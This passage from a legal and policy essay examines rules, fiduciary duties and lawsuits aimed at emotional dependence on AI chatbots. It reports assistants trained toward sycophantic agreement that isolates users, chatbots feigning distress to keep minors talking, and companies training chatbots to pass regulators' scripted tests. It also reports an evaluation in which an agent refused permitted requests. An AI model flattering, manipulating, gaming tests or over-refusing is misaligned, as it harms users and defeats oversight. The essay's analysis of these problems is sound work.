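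The rules exclude task-focused products such as workplace assistants and customer service tools. Even so, CADE reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main chatbots, suspended some AI-agent features after the announcement. This suggests that companies took the rules seriously, at least at first. The suspensions do not show whether users became less dependent, and no study of how the rules affected users seems to have appeared in their first five months.

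### American state laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early version would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

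Starting in July 2027, operators will send yearly reports on crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. These reports may show how companies handle emergencies, but they will not measure dependence.

SB 243 also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, a point Mills (2026) stresses in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. However, the plaintiff must have been injured by the violation, so private suits bring back part of the problem that feature rules are supposed to avoid. Someone who never received a reminder would have to show that its absence hurt them.

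A right to sue without proof of injury would deter companies much more. Suppose a law banned the feature from the first section, which earned $53.35 per user in present value, and gave each user a $1,000 claim that the company again had a 10% chance of paying. If users had to wait until harm appeared in year eight, the expected payment would be worth $46.65 today, and the company would keep the feature. If they could sue in year one because the feature itself was unlawful, the expected payment would be worth $90.91, and the company would drop it.

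New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. It covers adults as well as minors, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Washington passed a stricter law in 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors, including feigning distress when the user wants to leave and encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends. A regulator could test for both with simulated conversations. Oregon and Connecticut also passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026.

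Virginia chose to study the issue before legislating. Its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) examined two chatbot bills. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends that legislators target design features rather than content and review each law's effects after passing it. Few of the other laws require such a review, although nobody yet knows which of their safeguards work.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets the main protection | What an inspector could check |
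|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposal | Adults | Whether the off switch exists and works |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Minors | Whether the chatbot reuses earlier conversations |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | All users | Whether a reminder appears after two hours |
| California's SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra rules for minors | Whether a minor gets a reminder every three hours |
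| New York's companion law | In force | All users | Whether a reminder appears every three hours |
| Washington's companion law | Takes effect in January 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | How the chatbot responds when a minor says goodbye |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Some federal politicians want a single national standard in place of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress appears to have passed no general override since.

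The order directed that the proposed federal law should not override state protections for children, but this exception did not extend to the lawsuits. The exception still makes a rule for minors, such as California's three-hour break reminder, more likely to survive than New York's reminder for adults, which gives states that want their laws to last a reason to leave adults out.

Companies argue that they cannot reasonably build a different chatbot for each state. This argument is weak for rules requiring reminders, because a company could follow the strictest schedule everywhere. It is stronger when states define dependence or manipulation differently, because the same friendly reply might be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

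Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further. Whitford (2026) describes a July bill from two House Democrats that would make chatbot developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence. It would also make them disable harmful features, but again only for minors.

### Do reminders and off switches change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from social media and video, since researchers have barely tested these safeguards on chatbots. TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use, but they could enter a passcode and continue. Average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents revealed in a lawsuit by Kentucky. The documents also listed improving public trust through media coverage among the tool's aims, which a prompt could achieve without changing anyone's habits.

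Limits that people choose for themselves work better. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of them an app for setting daily limits. Over 12 weeks, access to the app reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the effect weakened only slightly over time. The app's limits were harder to ignore than TikTok's prompt, and some participants couldn't snooze them at all.

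A short delay can also help. David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 people who used an app called one sec, which interrupts them for a few seconds whenever they try to open a distracting app. The users gave up on 36% of attempts, and after six weeks they were making 37% fewer attempts. They had chosen to install one sec, so people may respond less to a delay required by law.

The closest evidence on default settings comes from a study of 76 Netflix users. Researchers at the University of Chicago had some of them turn off autoplay, and those users watched about 20 minutes less a day than the others. This shows that autoplay affects behaviour, but not that many people would find the setting and turn it off unprompted.

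The British trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that an off switch would reduce attachment if it made the chatbot less warm. But the trial assigned people to a version, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would let them choose. People who had come to want their chatbot more while liking it less might use the switch, but Jonas, who still likes his, would not.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human tell most users something they already know. Cheng and colleagues found that advice influenced people no less when they were told it came from an AI. The health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders could hurt people who confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else, by making them feel more alone. This is a reason to test reminders on isolated users before requiring them for everyone, but not a reason to reject off switches or limits that people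 choose themselves.

### Features that nobody has listed

A company that loses one feature can replace it with another. If a law bans streaks, a companion chatbot could instead mention each Friday how much it had enjoyed the week. The Digital Fairness Act has two provisions against this. Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital rules, and the Commission could update the Act's lists by itself. Sibony and colleagues welcome the updating power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets.

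Broad wording also helps, because Article 17 would cover any feature that encourages compulsive use if the company could have foreseen that effect. But the broader the wording, the more an authority has to prove. An authority can see a streak on the screen, but it would need an experiment to show that a Friday compliment encourages compulsive use, and the company would dispute the result.

This difficulty is greater for chatbots than for social media. Engineers can remove autoplay without changing the videos because it is separate software, but warmth and flattery come from the trained model and affect every sentence it produces. OpenAI already has a setting for how warm ChatGPT sounds, but a user who chooses less warmth may get a chatbot that is curter and still agrees with everything. An inspector would have to check how the model behaves after the user changes the setting.

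Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company could use the off switch as a defence, because someone who left a manipulative feature on would appear to have accepted it. The final text could prevent this by stating that an off switch never makes an otherwise unlawful practice lawful.

### Adults who get little protection

Legislators find it easier to protect children. The KIDS Act would apply only to products that minors can use, and California and Washington reserve their strictest rules for minors. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reports that Australia's lower house passed a bill in October that would require platforms to ban chatbot conduct that simulates intimacy and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships". The bill still needs the Senate's approval.

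There are good reasons for the difference. Children's judgement is less developed, and adults are entitled to form attachments that other people consider unwise. But adults lose friends and skills too, and they make up most of the participants in the studies described earlier. Companies that have to identify minors must also collect more personal data from everyone to check ages.

Rules for children could also help adults if companies ran one version for everyone. Companies seem likely to do this for cheap safeguards such as reminders, but much less likely to do it for limits on memory, which many adults value and which probably helps keep them subscribed. A company would have good commercial reasons to check ages and leave the adult product unchanged.

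### Time as a measure of harm

Several of these rules depend on session length because it is easy for companies to record and inspectors to check. Jonas spends about 550 hours with his chatbot over 18 months, but his evening sessions are too short to trigger China's two-hour reminder or New York's three-hour one. Short sessions can still foster attachment, as they did in the British trial. In the study of dependence scales, session length did not differ between users who felt dependent and those who did not.

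Companies also argue, for their own reasons, that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. TikTok took this view in its response to the EU consultation, according to the summary *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*. The point is true and weakens the case for strict time limits, but it also means that a company can't prove a product harmless by showing that sessions are short.

A reminder based on total weekly use would reach Jonas, but it would also reach a novelist who spends seven hours a week revising a book with an assistant. A better measure would be based on how the chatbot responds. A regulator could write a few hundred scripts in which a simulated user mentions cancelling plans, asks for praise or says goodbye, and then count how often the chatbot encourages the user to withdraw from other people or tries to keep them talking. The law could limit the rate of such responses, as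 it limits pollutants in exhaust fumes.

Companies would soon train their chatbots to pass the scripted tests, so the regulator would have to keep the scripts secret and replace them often. It would also have to check that the chatbot behaved the same way with real users after months of conversation, when it had far more information about them than any test script could supply. The scripts could only cover behaviour that somebody already suspected of causing harm. If a chatbot gradually made people care less about being contradicted, and researchers had not worked out which of its behaviours was responsible, the regulator would not know what to test for.

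## Duties of care and loyalty for AI assistants

A broad legal duty can cover harmful behaviour that no legislator or inspector has thought of. Doctors, lawyers and trustees already owe their clients reasonable care, and also loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first. Someone who owes a duty of loyalty is a fiduciary, and some legal scholars want the companies behind AI assistants to become fiduciaries too.

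Ruth, a hypothetical user, is 52 and works in a hospital pharmacy in Ohio. She pays $3 a month for the cheapest plan of a general AI assistant, and advertisers pay the company another $6 a month to reach her. A year ago she told the assistant that the hospital had cheated her by giving a colleague the promotion she wanted, and it agreed. Since then she has complained to it about her sister, her oldest friend and most of her neighbours. It has taken her side every time, and she now speaks to few of them.

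The company trains the assistant partly on which conversations lead users to renew. People with grievances renew more often when the assistant agrees with them, so the training makes it more agreeable, though nobody at the company planned this. In an A/B test, the more agreeable version raised the yearly renewal rate from 70% to 73%, so the company released it. With a million subscribers, that means 30,000 extra renewals, worth $3.24 million a year.

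### What Ruth would have to prove

Under the duty of care, Ruth would have to prove that the company behaved unreasonably and that this caused her a loss for which courts award damages. She has a fair chance of proving unreasonable conduct, because experiments by Cheng and colleagues had already indicated a risk of this kind of harm and a sycophancy test before launch costs little.

Proving a loss would be much harder. Ruth is angrier and lonelier than she was, but she isn't ill and hasn't lost money, and courts rarely award damages for a lost friendship. The company would argue that her sister may really have behaved badly. It could also avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions, even if they failed to help her.

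Under the duty of loyalty, Ruth would have to prove that the company owed her this duty and acted on a conflict of interest without her informed consent. She would not have to prove a loss. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a well-known English case, a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had gained while representing the trust to buy shares in a company. They acted honestly, and the trust, which owned shares in the same company, made money too. The House of Lords still held that both men had to hand over their profit, minus an allowance for their work.

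The difference matters for slow harm because it affects when someone can sue and what evidence they can use. The company would breach its duty of loyalty when it released the agreeable version to win renewals, so Ruth could sue before she lost her friends. A court could also use the company's own test as evidence of its profit, whereas nobody measured Ruth's judgement before she subscribed.

Making a company hand over its profits is a weak deterrent by itself, however, because a company that gets caught loses only what it gained. The harmful feature in the first section earned $53.35 per user, and a 10% chance of paying damages cost the company an expected $9.33. A 10% chance of handing over the earnings would cost it only $5.34. An order to hand over profits would cost more than damages did only if its chance exceeded 17.5%. That is plausible, since the claimant has less to prove, but the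 feature would still be profitable unless payment were certain, so the law would need to add a penalty. Such an order does deal well with delay, because a court can add interest for the years that have passed.

### Commissions and renewals

The duty of loyalty works best against hidden commissions. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who asks an AI agent for the best dishwasher within his budget. A loyal agent compares machines by his criteria, while a disloyal one might favour the manufacturer that pays its provider the most.

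Ruth's case is less clear because every paid adviser gains when a client comes back. A therapist who charges by the session isn't disloyal for hoping that patients return. It would be disloyal to keep a patient by working against the patient's interests, but proving that requires someone to decide what those interests are, and Ruth might say that she needed an ally. She doesn't have to prove a loss, but a court would still have to form a view of what is good for her, and perhaps of which of her changing values should count.

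A rule about how AI companies train their assistants would mostly avoid the need to prove that an assistant harmed a particular user. In the early 2000s, American regulators barred investment banks from paying research analysts for particular banking deals. The regulators did not have to decide whether any one recommendation had hurt an investor. A similar rule could bar AI companies from using renewals, time spent or advertising revenue to train how an assistant responds to personal problems. An inspector could then examine the company's training methods without assessing any user's friendships. The rule would not remove all sycophancy, because users also give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

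| Ruth's case | Duty of care | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Test for sycophancy and take reasonable steps to reduce it | Do not reward answers that win renewals at users' expense |
| Choosing a version | Check whether the one that sells better is likely to cause harm | Do not choose it for its sales if it serves users worse |
| Advertising | Avoid foreseeable harm from targeting | Do not exploit her grievances to sell her things |
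| Talking about her sister | Respond sensibly to signs of a crisis | Be willing to disagree, even if she might cancel |
| What Ruth must prove | Unreasonable conduct that caused a loss | A conflict of interest that the company acted on without her informed consent |
| What she could recover | Compensation for her loss | Her share of the extra revenue, at most $3.24 a year |

### From online platforms to AI

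The idea of applying fiduciary duties to technology companies comes largely from Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School. From 2014 he argued that online companies are "information fiduciaries" that resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust them with sensitive information and cannot see what they do with it. Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's. Companies could still make money from advertising, but they could not win users' trust and then use users' data against them. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard developed the proposal with Balkin. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill to impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress never passed it.

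In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that the idea of treating platforms as fiduciaries failed because it did not suit them. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of authority and a client whose trust makes them vulnerable. A social network has none of these in the usual sense. But AI companies market their products as advisers, therapists and companions, and so encourage the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects.

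### Stanford's proposal for AI agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposed a narrower duty in August 2026. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel with little supervision. The companies that develop and deploy an agent would owe the duty, since software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment. They would have four obligations:

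1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
2. Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

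The restriction on data would probably protect best against slow harm, because companies would need consent to use data for advertising or for training models. If it applied to Ruth's conversations, the company would need her consent to use them to learn what makes people renew. But the proposal covers a company only when its agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and only within that task. If Ruth asked the assistant to send her sister an angry message, the company would owe her loyalty in sending it, but not in the year of conversations that led up to it.

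Genasci Smith and colleagues would make a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions, a limit they take from the American pensions law of 1974. The limit makes the duty more predictable for companies. They would start with health care and finance, where professionals already owe fiduciary duties.

They think judges are unlikely to create the duty. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires the client to control the representative's actions directly, and users don't control AI developers in this way. So Congress or a regulator would have to act. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, even if Congress let users sue, because users can't see the steering and usually lose little from it. Among other measures, they want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer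 protection agency, but such reports would miss slow harm like Ruth's.

### Duties that arise from how an assistant presents itself

Marks thinks courts can act without new legislation. Judges have long decided from the facts whether a new type of relationship is fiduciary. For an AI system, they would consider how the company designs and markets it, how it describes itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. A chatbot's statements could therefore create a duty for its company. The duty of loyalty would forbid "the exploitation of emotional reliance", and the company could not exclude that duty through its standard terms of service.

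The disagreement with HAI is partly about which law applies. HAI's doubts concern the law of agency, while Marks relies on judges' wider power to recognise relationships of trust. A judge could accept both arguments. But courts are usually reluctant to find a fiduciary relationship between a business and an ordinary customer, so Ruth would be taking a risk. Her case would be stronger if the company had advertised the assistant as a confidant or told her that it would always look out for her, and weaker if she had simply come to treat a general tool as a friend.

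*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the design of chatbots. It argues that a company that makes its product behave like a human adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities, including a duty to disclose any conflict of interest that would lead a reasonable person to consider the assistant compromised. The company could still try to make its product engaging, but users' interests would come first, and the assistant would sometimes "gently challenge the user's impulses". In Ruth's case, it might ask how her sister would describe the quarrel.

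Critics may object that an assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and that tools don't owe loyalty. Erickson answers that a hammer doesn't give personal advice on every part of someone's life, and that the duty would fall on the company anyway. A harder objection is that a loyal assistant could become overbearing and refuse anything it calculated was bad for the user. Erickson would let it give information about vaping or gambling with a warning, but admits that it is hard to separate harms the assistant should prevent from risks people should be free to take.

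In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Columbia law professor Clare Huntington points out that the state already regulates close relationships, because good ones help people flourish and abusive ones do wide damage. Attachment makes people vulnerable. Family law often intervenes to correct an imbalance of power, and a similar imbalance exists between a user and a technology company. Family law also requires therapists to have a licence, but companies have marketed therapy chatbots without any comparable check.

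Huntington says in *The Law of Attachment*, an interview with Columbia University, "When you build for trust, you inherit duties of care." The article suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach from a chatbot and whether it has safeguards against emotional over-reliance. These questions fit Ruth's case better than HAI's proposal does, because they concern the relationship itself and apply even if she delegates no task. A court would still have to decide how much reliance is too much.

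Companies could also accept a duty of loyalty by contract. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such duty in any of them. All four made users bear most of the risk of relying on the product. By contrast, firms that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal protection for their communications. This suggests that a limited duty is commercially workable. But law firms insist on this term, and few people would ask a chatbot company for a similar promise.

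### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the closest Congress has come to a duty of loyalty for AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its main purpose is to promote competition, and it would require large online platforms to let people use AI agents from other companies.

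In return, the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give agents duties to their users. An agent could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm or defies the user's reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of a prudent person, and it could not use a person's data for advertising or behavioural profiling. No contract or consent could waive these duties.

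The FTC would enforce the law and count each affected user as a separate violation. It can currently seek more than $50,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty for a million users would exceed $50 billion. Courts would award far less, but even 1% of the maximum would be about 150 times the yearly revenue that Ruth's company gained from the agreeable version. A penalty of that size would make up for the weakness of only making companies hand over their profits.

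However, the draft covers only agents that people authorise to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. It would apply to Ruth's assistant if it managed her social media account, but not when it talked with her about her sister. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or someone tricks it into an unauthorised purchase.

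The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scrolling, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). On 29 June the House passed a version without this duty, by 267 votes to 117. The wider House package does include safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee unanimously approved a separate version on 5 August, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

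The Senate's version of KOSA would help with some dependence, because the text introduced in 2025 listed compulsive use among the harms that platforms must try to prevent. But it protected only minors, and it mainly covered services where users share content, play games or message one another, so it probably would not have covered a private chatbot. As of early December 2026, the two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text. KOSA and the AI AGENT Act will both lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

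### The British Online Safety Act

Britain already has a law with duties of this type, the Online Safety Act 2023. Search engines and services where users share content must assess and reduce the risks of illegal content, and protect children from harmful content. When they assess risks to children, they must consider features that increase use, such as autoplay. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

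Adults get much less protection. In 2022 ministers dropped proposed duties concerning material that is legal but harmful to adults. Under Ofcom's guidance, the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate, but a chatbot that only talks privately with one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to apply the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. This would not help someone in Ruth's position, because agreeing with her about her sister is legal.

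### Loyalty to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known objection to information fiduciaries comes from Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argue that directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large technology firms are, already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A platform that sells advertising earns more by keeping people online, so its interests conflict with its users' almost all the time, while a doctor's conflict with a patient's only sometimes. Khan and Pozen expected courts either to demand a different business model or, more probably, to weaken the duty to fit the existing one. They also feared the idea would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies.

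Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as employment law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Marks would limit the duty to a particular AI product and what it undertakes to do, so the company would not owe all its users loyalty in everything. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, but this gives users no right to sue.

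These replies deal well with the legal conflict but not with the commercial one. Ruth's company would give up $3.24 million a year by withdrawing the agreeable version, so it would look for the narrowest reading of its duty. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to push companies from advertising towards subscriptions. That would reduce the temptation to favour advertisers, but a company funded by subscriptions also profits when flattery makes people renew. Erickson suggests that loyalty could earn a company lasting trust, but the protests over GPT-4o's retirement are a reason to doubt this.

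### Testing for loyalty

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals*, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, also tries to measure loyalty. It has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Greenwood gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a written list of duties and what the user had authorised, then a request such as buying a television. Simple programs checked for specific behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. A larger model, gpt-4o, then judged whether the response matched what a loyal agent should do.

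The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. All seven failures were refusals of requests it should have carried out. In one, it declined to recommend a restaurant because the model dealt only with approved vendors such as Apple and Amazon. Training assistants to be loyal may therefore make them too timid to be useful.

The results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios included that check. The model passed all three, but a model that failed 63% of the time would still do so about once in 20 attempts. One of the scenarios also states outright that the agent earns a 3% commission on certain televisions. Ruth's assistant has no such information about its conflict. It agrees with her because its training rewarded agreement, so it could disclose every commission it knew about and still flatter her.

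An earlier version of the test had a related fault. In one case, a user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and a loyal agent was supposed to disclose a referral deal with one of the vendors. The request did not mention the deal, and the scoring program recorded a pass because it detected no commission. Greenwood later changed the program to mark such cases as not applicable. Ruth's case depends on whether an agent stays loyal over a long interaction and whether its training might override its written duties, and Greenwood acknowledges that the test does not examine either question.

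A regulator could test for some of this by varying how much the company stands to lose. It could have simulated users describe thousands of scripted quarrels to the assistant. Half the users would first ask how to cancel their subscription to the assistant, and half how to cancel a subscription to something else. If the assistant sided more often with users who asked about cancelling their subscription to it, that would be good evidence that the company's interest in renewals affected its answers. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often the assistant sided with the user, with the same error rates as in the earlier monitoring study, the regulator would need about 1,560 conversations in each group.

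This test would not catch an assistant that agrees too readily with everyone, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. To detect this, the regulator would need to know what the company rewarded in training, which versions it compared and why it released the one it did. In Ruth's case, the A/B test and the decision that followed would be much better evidence of disloyalty than her conversations. The law would have to require companies to record their reasons, because a company that expected an inspection might stop writing them down. The AI AGENT Act's June draft requires agents to keep records of what they do for users, but it does not require companies to record why they chose a model.

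## Lawsuits by injured users

Tort law, which compensates people for injuries that others cause, already lets users like Ruth sue the maker of a product that harmed them, even though Congress has not created a duty of loyalty. American users and their families have filed thousands of such suits against social media companies and, since 2024, a growing number against chatbot makers. Many of the plaintiffs blame months or years of ordinary use rather than a single accident.

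### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these suits combine several claims. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company breached its duty of care by behaving unreasonably. A design defect claim can rely on strict liability, under which a company may have to pay even if it was careful. In California, the plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known about a danger that users would not have recognised.

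Failure to warn is the easiest claim for a company to avoid in future, because a one-sentence warning on the sign-up screen may be enough. The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. A user whose assistant took her side would struggle to prove that a warning about flattery would have made her doubt the assistant.

All these claims require an injury that the law recognises. Courts compensate bodily harm and diagnosed mental illness, but they are wary of claims for distress alone. Product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses.

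The plaintiff must then prove causation. In California, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means that it contributed more than trivially but need not be the only cause. This helps people whose problems had several causes or whose existing illness got worse. It helps much less with the ten users in the first section who withdrew from their friends, of whom only four did so because of an app. Conduct is not normally a substantial factor in harm that would have happened without it, so each user would have to show that they were one of the four, but none of them can show this.

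Time limits are a further problem for slow harm. California allows two years to sue for a personal injury. The period usually starts as soon as the plaintiff has reason to suspect that someone's wrongdoing caused the injury, though for children it does not run until they turn 18. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant. She had suspected wrongdoing by 1978 but did not sue until 1981. The limit was then one year, and the state's Supreme Court held that she was too late. Someone who suspects a chatbot of isolating them and waits three years for better studies could also lose their claim. Some other states also set an outer limit that runs from the date of sale and can expire before the plaintiff notices any harm.

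### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The first of the social media suits to reach a jury shows that a claim about gradual harm can succeed. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian known at the trial as Kaley, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), but she joined Instagram at 11 according to *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026).

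Kaley's lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes and that she withdrew from her friends and family. She also developed depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. Her withdrawal resembles Jonas's, but she had recognised illnesses for which a jury could award damages.

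The companies mainly disputed that their platforms had caused her problems. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's records showed that she had spent only about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. But the jurors only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, not whether the platforms had created them.

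After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026. A claim needed the votes of nine of the 12 jurors, and ten consistently sided with Kaley. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. They then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportions. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

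The jury decided whether the companies had been negligent in designing the platforms and in failing to warn of the danger. It did not consider strict liability, because the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed those claims in 2023. The verdict was therefore narrower in law than Michigan Public's description of it as the first time a jury found that social media apps should be treated as defective products.

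In early June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but many other lawsuits are pending. The law firm McGuireWoods counted over 2,200 active cases in the parallel federal proceedings in February 2026. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $13.2 billion, though many plaintiffs would surely win less or nothing.

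The jury reached its verdict about 14 years after Kaley first used YouTube, and that delay weakens the deterrent. On the figures in the first section, even certain payment stops deterring a company once the delay reaches roughly 14 years. Punitive damages that double the payment, as Kaley's did, would extend that limit to about 21 years.

### The test cases that followed

Courts choose a few test cases from a large group of lawsuits so that the verdicts can guide settlement of the rest. K.G.M. is still the only test case in Los Angeles to reach a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies.

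Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October 2026. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began in childhood. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. just before the trial and with K.D.B. two days into jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant. On 2 November the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that Snap had settled with both (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), so the trial ended without a verdict.

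Settlements make companies pay, and the prospect of many more may influence how they design products. But the terms are often secret, so other companies can't easily learn what a harmful feature costs. A settlement also leaves the legal questions undecided, and companies can settle the strongest claims and fight the weaker ones.

These cases are also hard on the people who bring them. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that before the second trial, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence is relevant because violence at home can cause depression. A suit over slow harm opens the plaintiff's whole life to questioning, and someone who has only lost touch with friends may decide that suing isn't worth it.

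### The suits against chatbot companies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims against the company, its founders and Google to proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Their claims include strict liability and negligence, each for both design defect and failure to warn. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*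 (2026) notes that the Raines rely on the consumer expectations test.

*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 12 California suits to be coordinated and halted challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over (San Francisco County Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a memory that stored intimate details, and constant availability "capable of supplanting human relationships".

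The plaintiffs allege dependence almost exactly as researchers describe it, but they seek damages for more severe injuries. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three more suits that it expects to join No. 5431. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

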